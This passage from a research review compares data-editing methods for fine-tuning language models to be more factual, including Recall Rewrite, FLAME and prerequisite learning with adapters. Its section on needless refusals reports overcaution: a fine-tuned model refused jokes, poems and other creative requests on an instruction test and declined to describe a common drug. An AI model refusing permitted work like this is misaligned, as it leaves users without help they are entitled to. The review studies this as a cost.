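|---|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | 83.1% → 74.0% | 56.6% → 64.1% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concepts (NEC) | 79.0% → 71.4% | 43.9% → 66.3% | 12% → 27% |
| Invented nouns in real questions (RefuNQ) | 67.7% → 62.6% | 50.7% → 79.1% | 24% → 47% |

The model refused more questions of both kinds. The signal detection statistic $d'$, calculated from these figures, measures how well it told them apart. This measure stayed at 1.0 for invented concepts, rose from 0.7 to 0.9 for invented nouns, and fell from 1.4 to 1.1 for false premises. Recall Rewrite therefore mostly made the model less likely to answer and did not consistently improve its ability to tell the two kinds apart. A developer may still want that, because ordinary SFT had made the model too likely to answer. The test also measures whether a model detects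 something odd in a question, which is a different skill from recognising that it has little information about a real person.

### Why the model's own answers did not help

FLAME did no better than ordinary SFT in this comparison, although the paper *FLAME* had reported a clear gain. In its experiment with Llama 2 70B, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 44.7% with ordinary SFT to 49.5% with FLAME. On general instructions, judges preferred the two models' answers about equally often. Both studies used Open Assistant data.

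One explanation is that a base model's answers contain falsehoods, and FLAME trains on them unchecked. Becker and colleagues favour this explanation, and the Evidence Rewrite results support it, since checking the claims raised the share of supported claims from 34.0% to 42.3%. Model size may matter for the same reason. When Llama 2 70B wrote biographies before fine-tuning, prompted with solved examples, 53.1% of its claims were correct. A model with 4 billion parameters has probably learned fewer facts and makes up more. In the pilot with Llama 2 7B, training on the model's own biographies also brought no gain over the model without that training.

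Model size can't be the only explanation, because in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* models of about 7 billion parameters usually did better after training on their own unchecked claims than on human-written text. Those models also wrote much shorter answers. In the original FLAME experiment, the average biography also shrank, from about 48 claims to 39, and most of the claims that disappeared were false. In the later comparison, the biographies grew slightly, from about 28 claims to 30. So a model's own answers may help mainly when they train it to write less about subjects it knows poorly, and that depends on the examples that guide the base model as it writes.

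### Teaching the facts first

Instead of removing unknown facts from the targets, Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, make sure that the model knows them while it learns the task. They use two sets of LoRA weights, called adapters, which developers can attach and remove. The first adapter learns the facts from short statements, each paraphrased several times. The researchers then freeze it and train a second adapter to write the answers. Once training is over, they discard the first adapter:

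$$\theta_{\text{training}} = \theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{knowledge}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{use}} = \theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights and each $\Delta$ for one adapter. The second adapter never practises stating a fact the model lacks, because the first one supplies it. It can therefore learn how to turn stored facts into a biography without learning to invent them. The new facts disappear with the first adapter, so they shouldn't interfere with old ones in the finished model either.

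This works only if the second adapter, the skill adapter, learns to report whatever the model stores rather than depending on the particular adapter beneath it. To encourage that, Liu and colleagues train several knowledge adapters with different facts about the same invented people. One might store only the birth year of a fictitious Avery Linwood, and another only the birthplace. The prompt is the same in both cases, but the target mentions only what the current knowledge adapter stores, so the skill adapter can lower its loss only by responding to the model's internal knowledge.

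The method can also teach a model to abstain. The researchers leave some facts out of the knowledge adapter, or include too few paraphrases for it to learn them well, and train the model to answer questions about those facts with "I don't know". Because they invented the facts, they know which ones the model lacks without questioning it thousands of times.

Liu and colleagues report that their method beat existing ones on biographies, long medical answers and short questions. After they removed the invented facts, the skill carried over to real people. An outside model such as GPT-4 writes the fictitious material, so some of the gain could come from the quality of its writing. A comparison with ordinary SFT on equally well-written answers about facts the trained model had already learned would help separate the effect of the method from that of the writing.

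### Matching the method to the fault

The choice of method depends on whether a developer is more worried about losing correct answers to familiar questions, such as who composed *Norma*, or about getting made-up answers to obscure ones, such as where a little-known botanist was born. The entries below combine the experimental results with predictions based on the mechanisms.

| Method | Knowledge loss | Answering beyond knowledge |
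|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Reduced, since the model stores fewer new facts | Reduced, sometimes with too much caution |
| Filtering | Reduced | Little direct effect expected |
| UNIT-cut | Should fall | Less unsupported detail, but hardly any refusals |
| Recall Rewrite | Should fall | Less unsupported detail and many more refusals |
| Prerequisite learning | Should fall | Reduced, and can include abstention |

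Self-distillation and freezing weights address knowledge loss, while rewards that favour abstaining over a wrong answer address guessing. Either approach could be combined with edited data.

None of the data methods helps a developer who wants the model to learn new facts, such as the details of a company's latest products. For that, Becker and colleagues recommend further pre-training or retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval seems safer, because further pre-training on new facts can also damage the model's knowledge of old ones. Retrieval also gives the model access to the demonstrator's information.

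### Needless refusals and other costs

Editing the data can teach a model to refuse requests that have nothing to do with missing knowledge. Of the 302 refusals that Recall Rewrite put into the training data, seven replaced answers from which it had removed no claims, including the solution to a small logic puzzle about pizza. Another 107 replaced answers from which it had removed at most a quarter of the claims that depended on knowledge. Many of these were programming answers, where the helper judged that working code was no longer enough.

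The fine-tuned model repeated the mistake. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. These refusals account for its entire drop in score. It also refused to describe Lovenox, a common blood clot drug, though the model trained on the original answers had described it without error. Some of these refusals should be easy to prevent, for instance by never allowing a refusal when every claim has passed. Keeping the original answers to creative requests would probably help too.

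The helper model also introduces errors. One answer included the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten replies, but the questions also required the city, and three replies named the wrong one. The claim failed, while a nearly identical claim with better questions passed. Of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite removed, 19% had no contradicting answers. The model couldn't recall some of these. For others, the questions were too vague or the comparison was too strict. Becker and colleagues suggest using several helper models or human checks to find out how much the results depend on one helper's judgement and style.

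Edited data also fit only the base model they were made for. When Li and colleagues sorted the same set of about 169,000 facts for two models, 71,855 were unknown to Qwen2-7B and 67,324 to Llama 3 8B. The totals are close, but the two models may lack different facts. Even when the same untrained model was tested again, about one fact in ten changed category. A developer who changes the base model therefore has to repeat the sorting, and facts near the boundary will remain uncertain. Prerequisite learning is less affected, because invented facts are unknown to every model. The developer still has to train new adapters, but can reuse the text.

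Processing 3,468 examples with Recall Rewrite cost only about $44 in fees for the helper model, or roughly $13,000 for a million similar examples. The base model also has to answer more than a hundred short questions per example. This extra computation is a real burden for a small research group, though probably not for a company that trains large models.

Scale is a bigger uncertainty than price. The comparison of rewriting methods used a few thousand English prompts, each taken from the start of a conversation, and tested models mainly on descriptions of single people or things. Becker and colleagues repeated part of it with OLMo 3 7B, where Recall Rewrite raised support in biographies from 37.3% to 47.3% and refusals from 3 to 120. The effect was in the same direction but only about half as large. The benefit could shrink further in larger models, because they know more and so have fewer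 unknown claims to remove, or it could persist because people ask them harder questions.

### What developers have published

According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied these findings when it fine-tuned its Llama 3 models in 2024, making sure the examples were consistent with what the models had learned in pre-training.

Later releases provide indirect evidence. Becker and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Alibaba's finished version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. It declined to write 243 of the 500 biographies, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made more than twice as many supported claims. Overall, 60.5% of its claims were supported. Alibaba has not released the fine-tuning data or the intermediate versions, so outsiders can't tell whether the model declines so often because of its SFT data or because of later training.

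OLMo 3's public intermediate versions show that its caution appeared mainly with preference optimisation. Recall Rewrite, which used only SFT on a few thousand examples, produced a higher share of supported claims than the finished OLMo 3 model on WildHalu (82.7% against 78.5%), but a lower one in biographies (47.3% against 51.8%). Preparing fine-tuning data carefully can therefore achieve some of what developers now get from later stages of training.

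Simply using more fine-tuning data does not have the same effect. When Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Tülu 3, a much larger public collection than Open Assistant, the model did better on general tests of coding and following instructions. But only 34.4% of the claims in its biographies were supported, and it declined only one request for a biography.
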